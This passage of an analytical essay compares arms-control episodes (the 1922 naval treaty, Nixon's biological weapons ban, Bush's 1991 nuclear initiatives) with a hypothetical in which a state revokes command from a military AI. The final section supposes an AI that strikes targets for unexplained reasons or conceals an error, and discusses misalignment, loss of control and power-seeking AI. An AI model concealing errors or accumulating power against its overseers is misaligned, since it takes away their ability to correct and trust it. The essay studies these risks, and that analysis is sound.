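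A freeze on Pacific fortifications made the lower ratio tolerable to Japan. The United States, Britain and Japan promised not to build new bases or fortifications on listed Pacific territories, or enlarge existing ones. The list included the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Formosa but left out Hawaii, Singapore, Australia and the main Japanese islands. An American fleet attacking Japan would have to cross the Pacific and fight without a fully equipped base nearby, which shifted the offense-defense balance toward the defender. The historian Arthur Tiedemann, quoted by Arms Control Wonk, judged that the treaty secured the home territories of both countries but gave Japan "unchallengeable control in East Asian waters".

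Hughes gave up less with this concession than it seemed. Two senators on his delegation had said there was no chance Congress would pay for the Pacific bases the U.S. Navy wanted. He also let Japan keep the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that he had listed as unfinished but the Japanese insisted was complete. In return, the United States could finish two more ships and Britain could build two new ones.

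### Counting ships without inspectors

The treaty had no inspectors. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a study of agreements made between the world wars, found no sign that the negotiators of the naval treaties had even considered an agency to monitor compliance. Governments apparently relied on naval attachés, the officers at their embassies who report on foreign fleets. Most of the attachés thought they had enough information to judge compliance.

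The five powers could check one another's compliance because capital ships were few, large and slow to build. The treaty listed by name all seventy that they could keep. A new one was about as long as two football fields, took several years to build in one of a few large shipyards, and then had to go to sea for trials. Governments also had to tell one another when they laid the keel of a replacement, what its dimensions were and when they completed it. An attaché only had to check a short list against what he could see in port, whereas Lilienthal's consultants feared that inspectors looking for atomic weapons would have to search a country for secret factories.

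Germany violated the disarmament terms of the Treaty of Versailles far more often than the naval powers violated theirs, even though Allied inspectors had broad powers in Germany. The 1968 study attributes the difference to consent, because the victors imposed the terms on Germany whereas the naval powers negotiated theirs. That is probably part of the explanation, but rifles and reservists are also much easier to hide than battleships.

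The Pacific freeze was harder to check. Japan held former German islands under a League of Nations mandate and let no foreign naval observers visit them. American officers had scorned inspection at first, but they came to suspect Japan of fortifying the islands and wanted a better way to check. According to the study, Japanese records did not support the suspicion. Inspectors might have helped Japan as much as the United States, since the suspicion made American officials less willing to trust Japan's other commitments.

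### Cruisers and understated tonnage

Hughes had proposed limits for smaller warships too, including 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 for Japan. The final treaty limited neither their number nor their total tonnage. It only barred cruisers above 10,000 tons or with guns larger than 8 inches, and navies began building ships up to those limits. The historian Sadao Asada, whom Costlow quotes, writes that Japan took the lead in heavy cruisers and meant them as substitutes for battleships.

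Arms Control Wonk goes too far in calling the ten-year building holiday "a fiction" for this reason. Apart from Britain's two permitted ships, none of the three main powers laid down a new capital ship until 1937. In the 1930 London treaty, they also limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Its first article, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, extended the halt on capital ships through 1936. The competition in cruisers was real, but a 10,000-ton cruiser was no match for a battleship and cost much less.

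Observers could count ships more easily than they could measure their tonnage. The 1968 study concludes that the signatories appear to have honored the naval treaties. This is correct for the number of capital ships but overstates compliance on tonnage. Several Japanese and Italian heavy cruisers exceeded the permitted 10,000 tons. When the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* docked at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, the British could tell that it was well over the limit. The United States listed its carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* at 33,000 tons each by leaving out some 3,000 tons, which it justified with a clause about protection against air and submarine attack. Excesses of this size gave individual ships an advantage but did not upset the balance between fleets.

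### Japan's withdrawal

Japan's aims had changed by 1931, when its army seized Manchuria, and the 1922 limits now stood in the way of a larger empire. Some naval officers had hated the ratio from the start. On the day Japan accepted it, Admiral Katō Kanji reportedly shouted that war with America had begun. By the 1930s much of the Japanese public also saw the ratio as a claim of racial superiority. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the treaty. At a conference in London a year later, it demanded parity and walked out when Britain and the United States refused.

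The notice period gave the other signatories a long warning. Japan could not lawfully begin a new battleship until 1937. It laid down the *Yamato* that November and put it into service in December 1941, seven years after giving notice. This left enough time for a rival to build a response, but the United States moved slowly. Under its 1936 plans, the navy was not due to reach full treaty strength until 1942.

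### Restraint or weakness

Opinions of the treaty have changed over time. In the foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), the historian Ernest May writes that people in the 1920s admired Hughes's boldness, while critics in the 1930s saw wishful thinking. In the debates over the Baruch Plan, skeptics cited the naval treaties as proof that an agreement needed strict enforcement.

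Supporters credit the treaty with stopping an expensive naval race for about fifteen years and easing relations in the Pacific during the 1920s. Critics reply that it weakened the countries that took it most seriously. Costlow argues that Congress hesitated to pay even for permitted ships, because a later agreement might scrap them, and that American restraint may have tempted Japan to race. In September 1941 a Japanese government paper warned that the U.S. Navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, which gave Japan a reason to attack soon.

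Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation in 1930, blamed Congress and the president for the lack of new ships, not the London treaty. He was defending his own work, but the treaty limits were only ceilings, and the United States chose to stay below them. In 1939, more than two years after the freeze on fortifications had lapsed, the House still refused money to improve the harbor at Guam. Without a treaty, Congress might have built just as little while Japan built more. The critics have a stronger argument about expectations. Hopes for another agreement gave politicians a reason to delay, and they kept delaying after Japan had announced that it was leaving.

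### Conditions to look for in other cases

Capital ships had several features that made an agreement possible. Other weapons and powers can be compared with them one by one.

| Condition | Capital ships in 1922 | A case that did not meet it |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders can count it.** | Attachés could check seventy named ships. | Hughes proposed no limit on naval aircraft, because navies could easily adapt commercial ones. |
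| **It takes a long time to rebuild.** | A new ship took several years. | A navy could arm merchant ships within months, so the treaty restricted preparations in peacetime. |
| **The parties accept one measure of strength.** | They used tonnage. | Talks on cruisers failed in 1927, when the United States wanted larger ships and Britain wanted more of them. |
| **A small breach would not be decisive.** | One secret 35,000-ton battleship would have raised Japan from 57 to 64 percent of American tonnage. | A few hidden atomic bombs could have been decisive after a general ban. |
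| **The parties can give it up together.** | They had the same six months to disable their ships. | Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the last stage. |

Battleships were as easy to count in 1934 as in 1922, so these conditions cannot explain why the treaty ended. The treaty also depended on three governments that each preferred limits to an arms race, and on a concession that let the weakest of them accept a lower ratio. Japan left when its leaders no longer thought the bargain worth keeping. A capability such as AI command may be hard to observe at all, so it could fail the first condition even if both rivals wanted to give it up.

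## Giving up weapons first: biological weapons in 1969 and tactical nuclear weapons in 1991

In 1969 President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union, and in 1991 President George H. W. Bush did the same with most American tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range arms for use on a battlefield or at sea. The naval powers of 1922 had disabled their surplus ships in the same six months and could count what the others had left, but neither president had inspectors to check how Moscow responded. The Soviet Union secretly enlarged its biological program in the years after Nixon's decision. It announced cuts comparable to Bush's eight days after his speech.

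### Khrushchev's troop cuts and Osgood's rules

Nikita Khrushchev had already tried cutting troops first. Between 1955 and 1958 he announced three cuts totaling about 2.1 million men, and in January 1960 he announced another of 1.2 million. The Soviet Union carried out the early cuts, but they did not convince Washington that Soviet aims had changed. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, told reporters in 1956 that he would rather have the discharged soldiers standing guard than making atomic bombs.

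Dulles had a point, since Khrushchev said in 1960 that missiles would more than make up for the missing soldiers, and an aggressor that was modernizing its forces might have made the same cut. The United States made a similar exchange in those years, as its forces shrank and Eisenhower relied more on nuclear weapons. Khrushchev gave up little in this episode, which is one of Montgomery's cases of attempted reassurance. Khrushchev suspended the last cut in July 1961, during the Berlin crisis.

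Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, thought a first step could work better if a government designed it to prompt the other side to respond. In an October 1961 talk to Tocsin, a Harvard disarmament group, he found some hope in the arms race itself because the great powers had become used to responding to each other's moves, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961). He suggested that the United States withdraw from some foreign bases, or convert its early-warning system to work in both directions to show that it did not intend to strike first.

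Osgood developed the idea in a 1962 book, *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, and called it GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. Bunn (2023) explains the procedure in *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers*. A government announces a new, peaceful policy and takes a step that is large enough for the rival to notice but too small to endanger its own security. It invites the rival to reciprocate without saying how, because a suspicious rival would probably consider any specific demand excessive. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If the rival does nothing, the government keeps taking small steps, since a rival can easily dismiss one step as a trick. If the rival makes a warlike move, the government responds firmly enough not to look weak, but not so harshly that the process ends. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions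 50 years ago and today* adds that each step should be reversible, so that failure does little harm.

Bunn's first example of success is President John Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy announced a halt to nuclear testing, and the Soviet press printed the full text. Less than ten days later the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and within a month and a half they had completed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. In the following months each government announced cuts in military spending and in the production of nuclear explosives. They consulted informally but did not negotiate the cuts in detail or verify them.

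The example is weaker than it looks. Kennedy promised only to refrain from testing in the atmosphere as long as other states did the same, and the United States went on testing underground. Neither country had exploded a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere since 1962. The Cuban missile crisis had also recently given both a serious fright. Kennedy and Khrushchev were probably already looking for a way to reduce the danger, and a public first step helped them find one. It is much less clear that such steps can win over a rival who does not want an agreement.

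### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, Nixon renounced all biological weapons, including those that only incapacitated, and limited future research to defenses such as immunization. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) warned that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He said the review behind the decision was the first thorough one at the presidential level, and that the government had treated the subject as taboo when he sat on the National Security Council under Eisenhower.

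In private, Nixon relied on nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. His speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying that the United States would never use germs, so they were no good as a deterrent, and that if anyone used them on Americans, "we'll nuke 'em". Biological agents also had drawbacks on a battlefield, since they take days to make soldiers ill and a change in the wind can carry them the wrong way. Some of Nixon's advisers worried that germ weapons might one day give poor countries a cheap means of mass killing. Because the United States already had an enormous nuclear arsenal, it had much to gain if nobody developed germ weapons.

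Nixon was more cautious about chemical weapons. He promised that the United States would not use them first, but he kept the stockpile for retaliation. The order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), told officials to stop using the term "Chemical and Biological Warfare" and to refer to the two programs separately. According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, arms-control negotiators had always dealt with the two kinds of weapon together. Separating them allowed governments that still valued chemical weapons to agree to ban biological ones. They did not complete a ban on chemical weapons until the 1990s.

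In February 1970 Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins, poisons that living things produce. The Army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, including anthrax, tularemia and Q fever agents at Pine Bluff Arsenal in Arkansas, and the government converted the production facilities to other uses. In 1975 Senate investigators revealed that CIA officers had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the president's order. The amount had no military importance, but it showed that an American president could not be certain his own officials had obeyed him, and a foreign government had even less chance of checking.

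Some features of Nixon's step match Osgood's advice. He announced it publicly, explained it as a peaceful policy and said he hoped, in general terms, that other nations would "follow suit". But he gave up the whole category of weapons at once instead of in graduated steps, so he had no larger second step to offer in return for a Soviet response. He also could not verify whether a response was genuine.

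### A ban without inspectors

Britain had proposed a separate treaty against biological weapons in August 1969, and before Nixon's speech only Canada had supported it. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, and the two superpowers then settled the final text of the Biological Weapons Convention. States signed it on 10 April 1972, and it entered into force on 26 March 1975.

The convention bans the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition, retention and transfer of biological weapons. Leitenberg reports that the American and Soviet negotiators removed two important provisions from the British draft, a ban on research and a system of on-site verification. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Andrei Gromyko had wanted a similar arrangement for atomic weapons in 1946.

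Inspectors would have had difficulty in any case, because a laboratory that grows anthrax to test a vaccine, which the convention allows, looks much like one that grows it for a weapon. Lilienthal's consultants had raised the same objection to inspecting national atomic plants. Regular visits might still have made a very large program harder to run.

The United States lost little by accepting a treaty without inspection, because Nixon had already ordered its biological weapons destroyed. It had less reason to insist on verification than if the treaty itself had required it to give them up.

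### The secret Soviet program

At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons program. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated ever undertaken. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some belonged to the ministries of defense, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, a new organization that appeared to be civilian.

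Soviet scientists used genetic engineering to look for germs that could resist antibiotics and overcome vaccines. By 1990 they had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them, although the weapons in storage still contained older strains. The Soviet Union did not need a huge stockpile because it had at least seven or eight plants in reserve, which together could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of receiving an order. It could therefore have expanded its arsenal quickly under cover of a treaty that allowed peaceful laboratories.

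Leitenberg found no evidence for reports that the Soviet Union had put germs on intercontinental missiles. Soviet biological weapon systems used medium bombers, which could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska. The likely targets were China and NATO forces and installations in and around Europe.

Historians do not know why Soviet leaders made this decision. They began the program in 1928, when no other country had one, so American weapons were not the original cause. But the United States may have made matters worse. From 1965 the FBI and the Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American programs, and even after November 1969 a double agent reported that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive work. The National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of the year.

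According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's book suggests that the false reports may have led to the great expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. In 2014, however, Leitenberg told Congress that, judging by his interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, the deception did not affect the decision to violate the convention. Both statements can be true if the deception influenced which weapons the Soviet Union made but not whether it made them. The available Central Committee documents never mention the deception, but they date only from 1986 onward.

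If the false reports did matter, they undid part of what Nixon had tried to achieve, because giving up weapons can reassure a rival only if the rival believes it has happened. Nixon had publicly given up biological weapons, while another part of his government was giving Moscow reason to think he had kept them.

### How the West found out

The first strong public sign of the program came in spring 1979, when more than 60 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials correctly suspected a leak from a military laboratory, but Western scientists argued about the cause for years.

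The decisive evidence came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main Soviet research institutes, who defected in October 1989 by asking for asylum at the British embassy in Paris. British and American officials questioned him, and in March 1990, almost eighteen years after the Soviet Union signed the convention, their governments asked Moscow to end the program.

Between May 1990 and July 1991, Leitenberg writes, American and British leaders and diplomats raised the Soviet biological weapons program as many as fifteen times with Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the program existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. He was politically weak by then, and military officials often lied to him and the Politburo. Yet he was also making large and genuine cuts in other weapons, so his openness about missiles and tanks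 was poor evidence of what was happening in the biological weapons laboratories.

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted under American pressure that the program had existed and had continued until March of that year. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers responsible, but left them in their posts. In September 1992, after more defections, Britain and the United States got Russia to agree in a joint statement to allow visits to military biological facilities. Russian negotiators then stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Western aid programs did gain access to the Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites and found legitimate civilian work there. Three defense ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014, and the U.S. State Department's annual compliance report (2025) still has a section on Russia and the convention.

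Soviet cheating harmed the United States and its allies less than its scale suggests, mainly because no war broke out. For almost eighteen years, Western governments did not know how much they needed to spend on vaccines, masks and detectors, and in a war this could have led to heavy casualties among their soldiers in Europe. American germ weapons would not have protected those soldiers, because such weapons do not immunize anyone and the United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation. Most of the people known to have died from the Soviet program's weapons work were Soviet citizens in Sverdlovsk.

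### Bush's offer and Moscow's replies

By September 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up. Hard-liners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and thousands of tactical nuclear weapons were spread across republics that might soon become independent. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives* reports that the coup attempt convinced Bush that Soviet instability was a serious threat.

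Some of Bush's advisers had wanted to retire these weapons for years. General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had asked the Joint Staff to study how useful they were, and it had recommended eliminating nuclear artillery shells. The shells were expensive and unreliable, and more accurate conventional weapons could serve many of the same purposes. Paul Wolfowitz and the Pentagon's policy staff strongly opposed the recommendation. Brent Scowcroft, the national security advisor, had wanted to remove nuclear cruise missiles from ships since the mid-1980s.

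Bush announced his decisions on television on 27 September 1991. Gorbachev replied on 5 October, and Yeltsin went further on 29 January 1992, a month after the Soviet Union dissolved.

| | Bush | Gorbachev | Yeltsin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads** | Destroy all | Destroy all | Confirmed the pledge and said production had stopped |
| **Nuclear land mines** | None left | Destroy all | Confirmed the pledge and said production had stopped |
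| **Tactical weapons on ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft** | Withdraw all, destroy many and store the rest | Withdraw all, destroy some and store the rest | Destroy a third |
| **Warheads for air-defense missiles** | None left | Move to central storage and destroy some | Destroy half |
| **Bombs and missiles for tactical aircraft** | Keep a force in Europe | Offered to store them if the United States did too | Destroy half |

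The American ground weapons came to roughly 2,000 warheads, and the Navy removed about 500 more from its ships and submarines. Nobody outside the Soviet government knew how many tactical weapons it had, and estimates for 1991 range from about 12,000 to almost 22,000. Both leaders also took bombers and some long-range missiles off alert, and Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to nuclear testing.

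The withdrawals were quick. The last Soviet tactical weapons left Ukraine for Russia in May 1992, and in July Bush announced that the United States had brought home all the ground and naval weapons covered by his pledge. By contrast, the START treaty on long-range weapons, which Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, had taken nine years to negotiate. Negotiating inspections for tactical warheads, which are small and easy to move, would almost certainly have taken until after the Soviet Union broke up. Bush accepted less certainty about Soviet numbers in return for getting the weapons into fewer and safer places while somebody in Moscow still controlled them.

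Bunn presents this as another success for Osgood's approach, but Bush ignored much of Osgood's advice. He opened with a large step and made specific requests, asking the Soviet Union to destroy its nuclear artillery, short-range missile warheads, air-defense warheads and land mines. Gorbachev agreed to nearly all of it. By 1991 the two governments were no longer in the state of high tension Osgood had designed his rules for, and Gorbachev had his own reasons to gather up scattered warheads. The initiatives are therefore good evidence that unilateral steps can be much faster than a treaty when both governments already want the result, but weak evidence that such steps can change a hostile government's mind.

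### What Russia kept

The pledges of 1991 and 1992 were political promises and included no inspections or data exchanges. Russia later said that it had cut its tactical weapons to about a quarter of their 1991 number. American officials doubted that Russia had kept every promise, and in 2004 one said publicly that it had not fully kept those on ground-based weapons. The U.S. State Department (2023) still gave the initiatives their own section in its 2023 compliance report.

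Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia has about 1,794 warheads for what they call non-strategic forces. They assign about 767 to the navy, 488 to aircraft, 307 to air, missile and coastal defense, and 232 to ground-launched short- and intermediate-range ballistic missiles. The last figure is hard to reconcile with Gorbachev and Yeltsin's promise to destroy every warhead for short-range ground missiles. Russia may have kept old warheads or made new ones for newer missiles.

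These numbers are uncertain because nearly all the missiles, ships and aircraft can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, so counting them does not show how many warheads exist. Kristensen and colleagues have low confidence in their figures, and warn that the public debate depends heavily on the U.S. military, which tends to prefer worst-case estimates.

Although Russia broke its promise, it did not rebuild the Soviet stockpile, and it has only a small fraction of the tactical weapons that the Soviet Union had in 1991. American estimates of Russia's tactical arsenal fell from 2,000 to 4,000 warheads about fifteen years ago to 1,000 to 2,000 in recent years. In 2020 U.S. Strategic Command predicted a large increase, but Kristensen and colleagues find that it has not happened.

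Russia's remaining tactical weapons matter because the United States has only about 200, all of them bombs for aircraft. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* reports that Russia has rejected American attempts to negotiate limits and describes the weapons as an offset to the stronger conventional forces of the United States and NATO. During the Cold War, NATO had similarly justified its own tactical weapons as an answer to larger Soviet armies. By 1991 the West no longer needed them for that purpose, but Russia soon came to think it needed its own to offset Western forces.

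This gap has done political harm. Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* reports that Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, called Russia's numerical lead an "intolerable disadvantage" in February 2026. He criticized New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, for leaving out tactical weapons. The military harm is harder to see. Russia's tactical weapons help it threaten its neighbors and discourage NATO from intervening in Ukraine, but American nuclear artillery would hardly have prevented that. Bush's critics have a better case about bombs and sea-based missiles, because the United States could have kept more of them and they would be more useful now.

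### Why moving first was tolerable

In the earlier assurance game, disarming was worthwhile only if the rival had more than a 2/3 chance of doing the same. But suppose the weapon adds almost nothing to a state's safety, so that disarming alone is worth 1.9 instead of 0. The average payoff is then 4*p* + 1.9(1 − *p*) from disarming and 2 + *p* from keeping the weapon, so disarming is better whenever *p* is above 1/11. A government can then disarm first even if it thinks the rival will probably cheat.

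Nixon was roughly in this position. He saw no use for biological weapons, and the United States could already retaliate with nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence had gaps, because it works best when the victim can tell who attacked. A government might not be able to tell a deliberate epidemic from a natural one, but having its own biological weapons would not have helped it do so.

Bush had more to lose from a wrong guess, but he kept thousands of long-range nuclear warheads, bombs in Europe and the world's strongest conventional forces. Parts of his decision were also easy to reverse. Crews could have put bombers back on alert within a day or so, and the Navy kept its nuclear cruise missiles in storage for about two decades. Reversal became slow once the Navy had retired those missiles. Congress ordered a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines in 2023, with a target date of 2034. Nixon's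 decision was harder to reverse from the start because the Army destroyed the stocks and converted the plants, although American scientists kept the knowledge needed to rebuild.

Truman did not have this freedom in 1946, because he had no other force that could make up for the atomic bomb if Stalin cheated.

The conditions that made these first steps safe also made them less persuasive. Giving up an unneeded weapon proves little about a state's intentions, as Khrushchev found when Dulles dismissed his troop cuts. A rival may reciprocate anyway if it also wants to get rid of the weapon, as Gorbachev did in 1991. The Soviet leaders of 1971 wanted to keep their biological weapons, and the American example did not change their minds.

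## Revoking AI command while a rival keeps it

No government has publicly put an AI in general command of its forces, so none has had to decide whether to take such a command back. Published work mostly deals with decisions that would come before that one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the United States should not race China to build AI far more capable than people. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) asks when nuclear-armed states will take dangerous risks with AI. Any account of how a government would give up AI command after a war is an inference from such work and from earlier attempts to disarm.

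In the hypothetical case, two rival states come out of a war in which each gave an AI authority to order attacks. One government has begun to doubt its AI, perhaps because the AI struck targets for reasons nobody can explain, or concealed an error. Officials must decide whether to revoke the AI's command while the rival's AI still commands the rival's forces.

### Military AI in late 2026

In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, adopted a strategy to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered work on AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement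 not in statute. A later naval strategy calls for warships to have AI agents that keep working when an enemy cuts communications, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

In September Hegseth also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A four-star officer, not an AI, would lead this headquarters, which would bring together the services' scattered drone programs. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but the planners wrote that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act. The Central Intelligence Group began without a statute in 1946.

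AI already does much of the work of choosing targets. When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and supports command. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the total after a month at 13,000. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks and Israel struck thousands more. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that military operators have very little time to check such systems' recommendations. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports attribute the strike to outdated intelligence,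 ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings.

Other armed forces are moving in the same direction. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) describes two Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel, that process satellite images, intercepted messages and drone footage to find targets. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that Ukraine identifies targets almost in real time and that AI increasingly controls its drones. Under a program it calls "intelligentization," China plans to use AI to link its land, sea, air and space forces.

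AI command proper exists only in a narrow form. Since the 1980s, some warships have carried air defenses with an automatic mode that detects and shoots down incoming missiles once the crew switches it on. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he expects this area of machine control to grow over several decades until it covers whole fronts. In most other uses, the AI advises and a human decides. But when an officer must approve hundreds of proposed targets with little time for each, the AI is already making part of the decision.

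### The argument for keeping a doubtful AI

Four premises together suggest that a government would keep an AI it did not trust:

1. AI command gives a military advantage, or leaders believe that it does.
2. The rival will keep its own AI command, or cannot show that it has given it up.
3. Humans could not resume command quickly, and the government could not restore AI command in time if it needed to.
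4. The danger of keeping the AI looks smaller than the danger of revoking its command.

If all four are true, both governments may keep their AIs even though each would prefer that both give them up.

### Whether speed wins wars

Ferguson argues that no staff could manage hundreds of thousands of weapons a day, and that only AI could react fast enough to stop an attack by 10,000 AI-enabled drones or hypersonic missiles. A side that decided faster might win even with poor decisions. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors used "Terminators" that made bad decisions faster than humans could make good ones. If both sides reason like this, each has to hand more decisions to AI to keep up with the other.

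The war with Iran is evidence against equating speed with victory. By July the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and the few tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thinks leaders confused the pace and scale of the strikes with success. Ferguson draws the opposite lesson, that the United States did badly because it had too few AI-enabled drones. The war cannot settle this disagreement because humans still reviewed the targets, so it provides evidence about AI that recommends targets but little evidence about what AI command would have added.

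The belief that AI command gives an advantage can persist even if it gives none, and a government will act on that belief. A mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage helped cause the First World War, and AI Frontiers describes a similar belief today that AI favors the side that strikes first. Hegseth's strategy lists the speed of military AI adoption among the "decisive variables" of the period. After a victory, officials would probably give the AI some of the credit, whether or not it had helped.

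The advantage of AI command probably also varies by task. It should be greatest in stopping missiles and swarms of drones, which must be done within seconds, and smallest in deciding whether to widen a war. A government could probably take back decisions about escalation without losing much military advantage, while leaving its missile defenses automatic.

### What a rival could show

In the 1920s naval attachés could check a treaty by counting battleships. Nobody can count AI this way, as Rendall and colleagues point out, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Ferguson calls reliable verification of an AI treaty "nearly impossible" because governments can conceal or falsify software and training data. AI command may be even harder to observe than AI. The same drone with the same software can wait for a human's approval or attack without it, and an observer abroad would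 see no difference. A promise to revoke AI command might not even have a clear meaning, since nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan 2026).

A rival might still revoke AI command for its own reasons. Its leaders may have had the same bad experiences with their own AI. AI Frontiers reports that Chinese leaders want to direct military operations from Beijing and want machines that follow their orders. Leaders with these preferences might end AI command as soon as the war allowed.

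This is a good reason to think that the rival might revoke AI command, but in the earlier assurance game a state had to be more than two-thirds sure that its rival would. By Glaser's rule, what the rival says would be almost no evidence, since the rival would claim to have revoked whether or not it had. The rival's good intentions will not be enough unless verification can cover the people and procedures behind the software.

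### Handing command back to people

People may be unable to resume work they stopped doing years earlier. Scharre explains that armies have platoons, companies and battalions mainly because one commander cannot personally direct 10,000 soldiers. AI could coordinate 10,000 drones without those layers. An army that had dissolved them would have to appoint and train officers and rebuild its communications before humans could take over. In *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), published by CNAS, the Washington research institute where he works, Scharre adds that people who hand over more and more tasks will be unable to supervise them all and will have to trust the AI.

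There seems to be no public measurement of how long a large force would need to return to human command. The nearest precedent is a small one from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the U.S. Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. Humans were involved both times, but they did not understand what the system was doing, partly because of automation. After the second incident, the military effectively took Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion. It could do without the system because Iraq's air force stayed on the ground. Against an enemy with thousands of drones, the same order might have led to more deaths than the faulty system caused.

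But software may be easier to restore than a scrapped battleship. A government could keep the AI in storage, run its forces with human staffs, and switch the AI back on within hours if the rival attacked. Breakout time would then be short, and revoking AI command would carry little risk, as when Bush took bombers off alert in 1991. A government at peace might also have months to rebuild its staffs before the change. This premise is the weakest of the four because little evidence supports it and whether it holds depends on how much of the old organization a state has kept.

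Storage has drawbacks too. A surprise attack might succeed before the AI was running again. A stored AI would also fall behind newer models, and Hegseth has told his department that it cannot rely on models that are "months or years old". If the government had revoked the AI's command because it suspected misalignment, restoring the same AI in a crisis would bring back the danger. And switching the AI off would do little to reassure a rival if the state could switch it on again the same day. A short breakout time therefore makes it safer for a state to revoke first, but makes each side's revocation less reassuring to the other.

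### Comparing the two dangers

Hegseth has already made the comparison for adopting AI, telling officials in his strategy that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment". He gave no estimate of either risk. The naval strategy repeats the judgment, according to The Decoder. A government that reasons this way about acquiring an AI will probably reason the same way about keeping one. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival.

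Rendall and colleagues think such officials leave out the worst danger. A state may lose the race, or the race may cause a war, and both dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. But people may also lose control of AI altogether, which could end in human extinction. This could happen even if the AI were not hostile, because more power and resources would help it achieve almost any goal, and people could suffer as a side effect. If defeat by another state usually leaves survivors who may recover, even a small chance of losing control could outweigh a large chance of defeat.

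Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. An AI that could run an air campaign but was not superintelligent might do less damage, although it would already have weapons under its command.

Rendall and colleagues may be right about the size of the danger from misaligned AI, but governments may still act as if they were wrong. Officials can see a rival's forces and remember the last war, while their evidence of misalignment consists of test results and odd incidents that experts interpret differently. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, only 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction.
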